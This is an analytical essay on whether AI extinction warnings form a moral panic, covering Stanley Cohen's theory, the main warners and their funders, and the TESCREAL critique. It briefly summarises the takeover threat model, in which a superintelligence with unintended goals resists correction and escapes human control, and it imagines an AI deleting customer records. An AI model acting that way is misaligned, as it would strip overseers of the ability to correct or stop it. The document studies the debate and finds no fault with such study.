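# Warnings of human extinction from AI: who makes them, whether they amount to a moral panic, and what they do to policy

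## What is a moral panic, and what do people fear from AI?

A moral panic is a period of intense public alarm about a person, group or thing that people see as a threat to society. Scholars who use the term generally mean that the alarm exceeds the real danger. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its present meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how British newspapers, courts and police reacted to youth disturbances in the 1960s. Since 2023 the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity has spread from specialist circles to front pages, opinion polls and legislation, and some critics regard this as the latest in a long line of panics over new technology.

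### Clacton, Easter 1964

Cohen's case began on a wet Easter weekend in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. Young people filled the streets on the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years, with little to amuse them. Shopkeepers were losing trade, rumours spread that some cafés were refusing to serve the young, and a few groups started to scuffle and throw stones. The young people were dividing into Mods and Rockers, two youth styles that at first differed mainly in clothes and way of life. Over two days they broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested 97 people and charged 24, about one in ten of them with offences involving violence. One of the other charges concerned a sevenpenny ice-cream. The local estimate of the damage was £513.

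On the Monday every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading place. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen compared the coverage of this and later weekends with local papers, court reports, interviews and his own observations, and sorted its distortions into three types. The first was exaggeration, such as reports of wrecked dance halls along a seafront where residents knew of only one. The second was prediction. Almost every report assumed that the trouble would return, and when it did not, editors treated its absence as news, as in the *Daily Mirror*'s "Hastings – Without Them". The third was symbolization, in which "Clacton", "Mod" and even a fur-collared anorak came to stand for delinquency in general.

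Experts and officials then acted on this picture. In Cohen's general account, editors, bishops and politicians defend the values they see under attack, accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and the authorities find ways of coping, after which the problem fades or gets worse. In the days after Clacton, papers reported calls for the Home Secretary to hold an inquiry or take firm action. Two years later the town's police had a "Mods and Rockers patrol" with specially issued walkie-talkies. On one quiet holiday, they used them only to help two lost little boys. Some of the errors lasted for years. Newspapers had reported that a boy in Margate offered to pay a £75 fine by cheque, though he had no bank account. In 1968 Cohen heard the story told at a magistrates' conference as proof that fines had no effect on affluent hooligans.

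Cohen also argued that the reaction made the behaviour worse. Publicity hardened the division between Mods and Rockers and drew spectators. He borrowed from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins the idea of a spiral in which punishment isolates a group, its members come to see themselves as outsiders and break more rules, and more punishment follows. In the introduction to the 2002 edition, he called this link between panics and the groups they target the weakest part of the book. His account of the press and the authorities has held up better, and later writers have mostly used that part.

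Two of Cohen's terms recur in the debate about AI. A *folk devil* is a person or group that people portray as the source of the threat, as newspapers did with the Mods and Rockers. A *moral entrepreneur*, a term Cohen took from the American sociologist Howard Becker, is a person or group that campaigns to get the public to see something as a social evil and act on it. Becker's example was the campaign behind the US Marijuana Tax Act. Using these terms doesn't establish who is right, since campaigners against slavery were also moral entrepreneurs by this definition.

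Powerful groups can be hard to cast as folk devils. In 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, in London, and the failed investigation led to an official inquiry that found institutional racism in the police. Cohen asked why no full panic followed. Part of his answer was that a panic needs a target with little power to answer back, and the police had both power and newspapers willing to defend them.

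Calling a reaction a moral panic implies that people exaggerate a problem, compared with what better evidence shows or with more serious problems. It does not imply, he wrote in 2002, that the problem doesn't exist or that the people who worry about it are deluded. He even hoped to encourage "something like moral panics" about mass atrocities, which he thought the public and the media were too ready to ignore.

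### Five criteria, and how to measure them

Cohen described a moral panic as a series of stages. In 1994, the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda instead proposed criteria that researchers can check one at a time.

| Criterion | What it means | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Worry about a group or thing, and about its effects, rises | Ask the same poll question repeatedly; count news stories and lobbying |
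| Hostility | People turn against those they blame and treat them as an enemy | Code news reports and speeches for blame; ask poll respondents how they regard the accused |
| Consensus | A large part of society, or of some section of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the fault of the accused | Take the share who agree, and see whether it holds across parties, ages and classes |
| Disproportionality | Concern exceeds the actual danger | Compare the public claims with the best independent estimate of the harm |
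| Volatility | Concern erupts suddenly and soon subsides | Plot polls and coverage month by month and look for a spike |

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of a panic in the Netherlands over ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. They surveyed a panel of Dutch people several times during 2023 and collected 2,056 articles from eleven news outlets. They used software to class each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and matched the articles to what each respondent reported reading. They found no clear sign of a panic in the news or among the public, and exposure to news ultimately made no difference to how people judged ChatGPT's effect on society. However, the study covered ChatGPT's influence in general, which is a much broader subject than extinction. It also did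 not measure how dangerous ChatGPT was, so even a sharp rise in fear could not have shown that the fear was excessive.

Disproportionality is the hardest criterion to apply. Critics of moral panic research ask how anyone can weigh a reaction against a danger when the two have no common unit, and why the sociologist's estimate of the danger should count for more than the public's. Cohen granted much of this, admitting that feelings and symbols do not reduce to statistics and that liberal scholars had mostly used the concept against conservative alarms. He still thought the judgement was possible in many cases. For example, if a country receives about 200 fraudulent asylum claims a year, a politician who says that bogus claimants are flooding it has exaggerated.

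That example works because someone can count the claims. Human extinction would happen only once, so there are no past cases to compare the fear with. Anyone who calls such a fear disproportionate is also making a forecast. Cohen rightly held that extrapolations to the future can be scrutinized too, but this has to be done by examining the reasoning behind them.

Volatility raises a smaller difficulty. Some scholars argued that separate panics had given way to a permanent one. Cohen answered that a permanent panic is a contradiction, since a panic by definition subsides on its own. On his view, a concern that lasts for years and becomes established in institutions needs another name, even if it started with a burst of headlines. He also listed alarms that had some features of a moral panic but never fully developed into one, including those about computer hackers and cloning.

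### From youth gangs to machines

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner extended the idea of moral panic to new media. In a *media panic*, as she called it, the media both start and carry the discussion, people argue emotionally about whether a new medium is good or bad, and the worry centres on children. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, places the alarm over social media in the same line as earlier alarms over penny dreadfuls, pinball machines and comic books.

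Alice Marwick coined the word *technopanic* for moral panics over contemporary technology. Her paper *To Catch a Predator* compares the alarm over online pornography in 1996 with the later alarm over sexual predators on MySpace, an early social network. In her account, both moved from press coverage to legislation. The MySpace alarm produced a bill in the US Congress, the Deleting Online Predators Act, that would have made schools and libraries block social sites. Marwick accepted that both panics had roots in legitimate concerns, and said the extent of the harm was not her main interest. But she also called the legislation misguided and argued that the press had built the problem out of a few sensational cases. That argument is a judgement about the extent of the harm, which is difficult to avoid when calling something a panic.

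Thierer (2013) argued in *Technopanics* that appeals to fear in internet policy often lead to the precautionary principle, the rule that restrictions should come before proof of harm. Under this principle, a technology's makers must show that it is safe.

The psychologist Amy Orben asked why such episodes keep coming back. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, named her model after Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever. It has four stages:

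1. **Panic creation.** A new technology spreads, and people connect it with some change in society that already troubles them. Technological determinism helps: this is the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. Orben cites a study in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by standing up to technology companies, and sometimes escape harder subjects such as inequality. They leave the search for answers to scientists.
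3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists treat the technology as something wholly new. Lacking a shared theory, they begin by asking whether it harms all its users alike, and only later ask which users, which content and in what circumstances. Their predecessors went through the same steps with the previous technology.
4. **No progress, and a new panic.** The results come too late to guide policy. By then another technology has caught the public's attention, and the work starts over.

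Orben thought the idea of a moral panic explained why people become so worried, but not how politicians and scientists help start the cycle again. She based her model on media that children use in their spare time, from radio to smartphones, and the scientists in it are mostly psychologists. Her definition of a panic is also looser than the usual one. She defines a technology panic as a time when the population is intensely worried about a technology, whether or not the worry is excessive.

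Orben also did not conclude that governments should wait for better evidence. She drew on David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. Policy on new technology may therefore always be something of a gamble. Orben later developed this argument in a *Science* paper with J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they argue that companies release products, including generative AI, to millions of people before completing basic safety tests, and then point to the lack of hard evidence when governments try to intervene. A long record of false alarms does not rule out real harms that research was too slow to catch.

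### The claim that AI could end humanity

People who warn of extinction begin their argument with AI companies' efforts to build systems more capable than people, which may succeed. A system that far exceeded the best human abilities in nearly every field would be a *superintelligence*. Developers train such a system by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, rather than writing its goals line by line. They cannot yet check with confidence what aims the training has produced, so the system's goals could differ from ours. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources, so one with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction. If it were also more capable than the people trying to correct it, they could lose control of it permanently, and humanity could die out or survive without any say in its own future. The argument does not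 require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. Some opponents doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon, or at all, while others expect training to produce acceptable goals or people to keep the means to stop a system that goes wrong.

*Existential risk* usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An *extinction warning* here means a public statement that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

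Most other fears about AI don't depend on a machine escaping human control. A person who loses a job to software may suffer because the software does exactly what its owner wants. A hiring program that rejects qualified women reproduces a prejudice in its data, and its makers can find the fault and correct it. In cases of misuse, such as fraud or a cyberattack, a person intends the harm. Misuse is the hardest of these to separate from the fear of extinction, because someone who used AI to design a pandemic could conceivably kill a very large part of humanity even if the AI stayed under human control. These differences matter when interpreting evidence, because a poll that asks whether people worry about AI will count a graphic designer who fears for next year's income together with someone who fears extinction.

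### Frames, agendas and three questions

News coverage can influence which issues people and governments think about, even without persuading anyone of a particular view. This is called *agenda-setting*. Cohen described three roles for the media in a moral panic: setting the agenda, passing on campaigners' claims in sharper or simpler form, and sometimes making claims of their own.

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that selects its cause, its victims and its remedy. Suppose an AI system deletes a company's customer records during a routine task. Two journalists could report this accurately in every detail but frame it differently. One might present it as a faulty product, with a careless supplier as the cause, the company as the victim and a lawsuit as the remedy. The other might present it as an early sign that people cannot control such systems, which makes everyone a potential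 victim and a halt to development the natural remedy.

People who argue over extinction warnings often mix up three questions that need different evidence. Polls and counts of news stories can show whether the fear is widespread, but not whether it is warranted, which depends on how AI systems work and what later ones could do. The third question is who gains money, votes, attention or reputation from the fear.

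An answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a paper on fears for the young, reports that people worry less about a technology's effect on youth if they have personal experience of it. This helps explain why new things alarm people, but it does not show that any particular new thing is safe, and the paper allows that a truly dangerous innovation could still appear. Whether someone profits from a claim is an equally poor guide to whether it is true. In Orben's account politicians profit from alarm about technology, and in her later work with Matias companies profit from doubt about its harms, so if profit discredited a position, it would discredit both.

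Cohen noticed in 2002 that when experts reach opposite conclusions about a technical risk, the dispute tends to shift to their methods, and then to their character and their right to speak. The dispute over AI extinction has shifted in the same way, and much of it is now about the people who give the warnings.

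## Who warns that AI could end humanity, and who pays for the warnings?

Extinction warnings come from four overlapping groups: senior scientists, the heads and staff of AI companies, two intellectual movements that developed partly online, and organisations that campaign for government action.

The most prominent scientists who warn that AI could end humanity are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They helped develop neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for that work. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, also gives this warning. So do company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their companies are trying to build the kind of system they warn about.

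The first of the two movements, the rationalist community, formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, and its members try to improve how people reason and make decisions. The second, effective altruism, tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Many people in both came to believe that even a small chance of extinction deserved a large share of that money and work. Much of the academic study of AI safety grew out of these movements. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this work to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership.

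These movements also influenced the companies. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who studies how the media cover technology, quotes him in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. His examples include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who posted on LessWrong in its early days, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. Habryka has an interest in making his forum look important, but his examples are specific. If he is right, the same circle helped inspire both the warnings and the companies they are about.

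The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the oldest of the campaign groups. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and in February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for American AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco combines research with advocacy. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, organises street protests, while ControlAI in London lobbies legislators to support limits on superintelligence.

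### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Three collective statements brought these groups together in different combinations. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use that time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. If the labs would not pause, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first wave of signatories on 29 March, and their number later reached 31,810.

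That total is a poor measure of how many people feared extinction. The letter's organisers also warned about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and people could sign for those reasons alone. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed even though he rejected the idea that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control. According to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), he worried more about "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists.

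The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, focused much more narrowly on extinction. Released on 30 May 2023, its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explain on the statement's web page that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help. An announcement on an effective altruist forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, gave the more political aim of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. In Cohen's terms, this is openly the work of moral entrepreneurs.

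Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the extinction statement, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. People from well outside computing also signed, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and that staff had verified signatories by email or personal contact.

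The sentence commits its signatories to very little. It contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign it, and people building AI could sign it and carry on. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had agreed only that both deserved priority.

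The third statement made an actual demand. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Russell argued that this was a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers say it could cause extinction, and hardly a ban in the usual sense. But the requirement for public buy-in would keep the prohibition in force if the public still didn't want superintelligence after scientists had agreed it was safe.

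*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own account of the launch, lists an odd mixture of signatories. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; evangelical leaders; an adviser to the Pope on AI; five Nobel laureates; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The list names no head of a major AI company, so the executives had stopped signing while the scientists continued. Signature counts vary, probably because they date from different times. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number above 50,000 soon after the launch. One copy of the statement's own site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's main site gives 134,015. As with the pause letter, people could sign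 for reasons other than extinction, since the preamble also mentions jobs, civil liberties and national security.

### The money on each side

The largest funder of work on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving reports its funding totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Policy Institute* and *Grant to AI Futures Project* describe two of his larger recent grants. The Future of Life Institute owes its size to a single gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum. Governments and companies also fund this work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI)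 runs a fund for research on keeping AI under human control, and the fund's backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

On the other side, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others set up an American political committee called Leading the Future in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
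|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024; $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical AI safety and security, and bringing people into the field |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million in 2025 | The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $2 million in 2025, including $500,000 in matching funds | The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development |
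| Vitalik Buterin | Over $500 million in 2021 | The Future of Life Institute |
| UK AISI and partners | £27 million since July 2025 | Research on alignment, meaning how to make AI follow human intent |
| Leading the Future | Over $100 million in pledges at its launch in August 2025 | American election campaigns |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Most of the categories it names are technical, so these sums don't measure spending on warnings. A researcher who tests whether a model obeys instructions may never mention extinction in public. The label "AI safety" adds to the confusion. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many people define the field by catastrophic harms from future systems, although the words could cover any harm from AI. Donors also fund work that isn't about extinction. In 2025, for example, the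 Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell.

The two sides' figures are also hard to compare. Leading the Future spends its money on elections and opposes regulation regardless of why it is proposed, so it could oppose a candidate who wants stricter rules on chatbots for children but has never mentioned extinction.

Some of the money reaches government more directly, through fellowships. In a forum post, dschwarz, the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, advertised an AI Safety Fellowship at TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices to help write policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, runs a similar scheme. Congressional offices have few technical staff, so a fellow who understands AI can matter a good deal. Members may not know which donors paid for the help.

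Weiss-Blatt thinks money explains much of the alarm. She holds Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. Their funding is a reasonable explanation of why so many organisations exist, but it explains less well why people believe the claim. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out and just before the warnings reached the front pages. Tallinn became worried by reading Yudkowsky's essays and started giving afterwards. Russell was giving warnings by 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy funded his research centre. Open Philanthropy did fund AI safety research at Bengio's Montreal institute in 2017, before he began to warn publicly about extinction in 2023, by his own account after changing his mind. But the grant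 is weak evidence that a donor changed his mind, because it was made six years earlier.

### Is there a single "AI safety community"?

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how these beliefs spread and hold together. In Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues' *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where this happens:

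- web forums and career advice, which draw people in and direct them to jobs
- AI forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful systems will arrive
- research papers on AI safety, many of which circulate on the same forums
- prize competitions, which pay for essays and research on questions that the community considers important

Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the result with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a reading group at university, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. At each stage, the people who teach her about the risk are also her friends, and they often help her get her next job. The researchers worry that moral convictions and claims to knowledge become hard to separate in such a community, and that its members carry both into companies, universities and government.

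People inside the field have made similar complaints. AI safety researchers interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named too little independent thought as one of their community's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks, but perhaps also gave up some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual world outside universities.

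Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Economists also train, hire and cite one another. The field has also grown since the study. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300). Their definition includes a lot of work on security and on how models function, and probably not everyone who now does that work came in through a reading group.

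### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much harsher argument about the same people. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- **Extropianism:** an early, strongly optimistic branch of transhumanism.
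- **Singularitarianism:** machine intelligence will soon grow so fast that it transforms the world.
- **Cosmism:** intelligent life should spread through the universe and remake it.
- **Rationalism:** the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism:** the movement that supplies much of the funding for work on AI risk.
- **Longtermism:** improving the very distant future is a central moral priority.

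*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises the case against the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind this race descend from the British and American eugenics movement, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Gebru and Torres say that eugenicist attitudes such as racism and ableism persist among the people building AGI. They also say that these people's systems harm marginalised groups, while talk of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability.

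Their account also explains why the same circles produce both enthusiasm for AI and dread of it. If a technology could create a paradise, it could presumably destroy humanity too, and someone who believes both has a motive to build it first. Torres thinks the people who want to race ahead and the people who fear extinction hold nearly the same vision of the future. Habryka's list of company leaders who absorbed ideas from LessWrong fits this part of the thesis rather well.

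Critics call the argument guilt by association. The essay *Against TESCREALISM* illustrates this with an invented ideology, "Demotism", defined as rule in the name of the people. Demotism includes democracy, fascism and communism, so by the same reasoning democracy shares the blame for the victims of the other two. Other critics object that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres has replied that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animals do not count as TESCREALists. Globaia's simplified guide to the paper also warns that not everyone connected with these movements holds all the views.

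The objection is decisive against anyone who uses the acronym to dismiss the risk of extinction. The argument that training might give a powerful system the wrong goals has no premise about eugenics, and its soundness doesn't depend on who made it first. The objection has less force against Gebru and Torres's main project, explaining where the ambition to build AGI came from. Anyone who traces an influence has to trace associations, but they also need evidence that the old attitudes still shape decisions today, which is harder to find.

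Silva and Oduro, who accept the thesis, found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers they identified mentioned race and none named Black communities. These figures are weak support for the thesis because Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single label and defined "ethics" to include discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would have been classed as ethics rather than safety. The thesis also doesn't easily explain why evangelical leaders and a papal adviser signed the 2025 statement, since they are unlikely to have taken their views from a movement that wants to replace humanity with something better.

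### What shared footnotes prove

A milder version of the argument concerns only who cites whom. On 6 October 2026 the American journalist Josh Marshall published *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* on Talking Points Memo, the political news site he founded. He called rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists the "REL nexus", and wrote that they seemed to be everywhere, both among the people developing AI and among those warning about it. A friend replied that the risks could be real even if the people warning about them were strange, and sent him a recent report from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military.

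Marshall reacted two days later in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. He liked the report's advice, which was roughly to establish that new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them, and to give public institutions a say. But he wrote that its footnotes led "overwhelmingly" to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, or to institutes connected to them. He saw a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem", because he thought these authors' ethics questionable and their reasoning sloppy. He did not conclude that the danger was imaginary, but complained that he had no reliable source from which to judge it.

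Citations can show that several seemingly independent sources all rely on the same one. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. If a think tank, a parliamentary committee and a newspaper each repeat that figure and cite Ord, a reader may think three bodies have confirmed it, when all three are relying on one man's judgement. If RAND's estimates of the danger likewise come from a few authors, RAND's reputation adds nothing to them.

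But Marshall gave no count and did not separate the footnotes by purpose. A report might cite Bostrom for popularising the term "existential risk", not for any claim about how large the risk is. In a young field almost everyone cites the founders. A 1985 report on nuclear winter would have relied heavily on Carl Sagan and a handful of colleagues because few others had published on it.

A citation doesn't imply agreement. The pause letter cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and others, who publicly rejected the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had expressed concern about the use of their work. The critics also draw on a small circle of sources. Silva and Oduro base their description of the AI safety community largely on work by Ahmed's group and by Gebru and Torres, and by Marshall's test that would count against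 them too.

A more useful question is whether anyone outside the circle has checked the claims. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations. He coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing an outside check could be as high as 28%. These were technical papers, not forecasts of extinction. Nobody can replicate such forecasts, but some of their premises can be tested, such as whether training produces goals that developers did not intend. Applying the same check to the RAND report would mean finding the sources it cites for those premises and seeing whether people with no stake in the answer have repeated the work.

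## What did the best-known warners say about AI earlier?

Seven of the people best known for extinction warnings have at some time promoted, funded or built advanced AI. Critics cite this as a reason to distrust them, and supporters cite it as a reason to believe them. Both arguments depend on whether each person's warnings came before or after this involvement, and the order varies a good deal.

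| Person | Promoted or built | First warned about AI | What came next | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | An institute to create self-improving AI, 2000 | Changed his mind in late 2002 | Research on safe AI, then a campaign to stop development | Conversion before building anything |
| Nick Bostrom | The World Transhumanist Association, late 1990s | 2002 paper; *Superintelligence*, 2014 | *Deep Utopia*, 2024, a book about a future in which AI goes well | Belief in the danger from early on |
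| Elon Musk | OpenAI, 2015; xAI, 2023 | 2014 | Signed the pause letter, 2023 | Warning while building |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, 2015 | February 2015 | Still runs OpenAI | Warning while building |
| Dario Amodei | Language models at OpenAI; Anthropic, 2021 | Joined a debate on the risk in 2013, mostly as a sceptic | Called for slower progress, 2026 | Warning while building |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks, from the 1970s; at Google, 2013 to 2023 | Private doubts by 2015; public warnings in 2023 | Left Google to speak freely | Conversion after success |
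| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks, from the 1990s | 2023 | Founded LawZero, a non-profit for safer AI, 2025 | Conversion after success |

### From transhumanism to warning

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was seventeen, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explained how to bring it about. Programmers would write a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, and each redesign would make it better at the next one. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

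He was in a hurry because he thought people would use nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom, in a war that could destroy humanity. He believed a superintelligence could prevent this if it arrived first. He hoped for "no interference from politicians, no fad television programs about the Singularity". If governments did regulate AI, he was prepared to evade the rules, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to pursue a revised version of the plan.

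Eliezer Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. By 2001 he had accepted that a superintelligence might not be friendly, but he carried on because he didn't really believe that the project could fail. In late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had built them, and concluded that they would have been fatal. He had also argued that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to a careless rival, but he now thought that winning was no help if the winner's own machine killed everyone.

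Even then he didn't want AI development to end. In 2013 he still hoped that a sufficiently careful project would build a safe superintelligence. By 2023 he had given up that hope. Although he had once planned to evade regulation, he now proposed some of the strictest anyone had suggested. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres.

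Bostrom had no such turning point. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), he joined an online group of Extropians in 1996 and soon co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and less libertarian. Bostrom called this background "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". But his 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end.

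He also remained hopeful about AI. In 2015 he told AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, and called it "the portal" to humanity's long-term potential. He wore an ankle band with the contact details of a company that will freeze his body when he dies, in case later technology can revive him. He admitted to Khatchadourian that he talked more about the risks than the benefits, partly because describing the pitfalls seemed more useful, so his public work makes him look gloomier about AI than he was.

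Yudkowsky and Bostrom based their early warnings on reasoning about what a much more intelligent machine would be able to do. In 2002 no AI system came close to what they described, so they could not have drawn the warnings from observation, and the warnings are only as good as the reasoning behind them.

### Warning while building

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. In December 2015 he and Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI. They told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it.

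The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this idea within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), arguing that distributing AI widely might prevent a monopoly but would make an accident more likely. He compared it to preventing any one country from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for a home-made bomb, which is liable to explode if the builder makes a mistake. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter, which he signed.

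Altman first warned about AI in February 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He had no AI company then and was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine might destroy us out of indifference, much as we wash our hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He recommended Bostrom's book and called the belief that such a machine was impossible or very far off "sloppy, dangerous thinking". In a second post, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints with the first, he asked governments to regulate the development of such machines.

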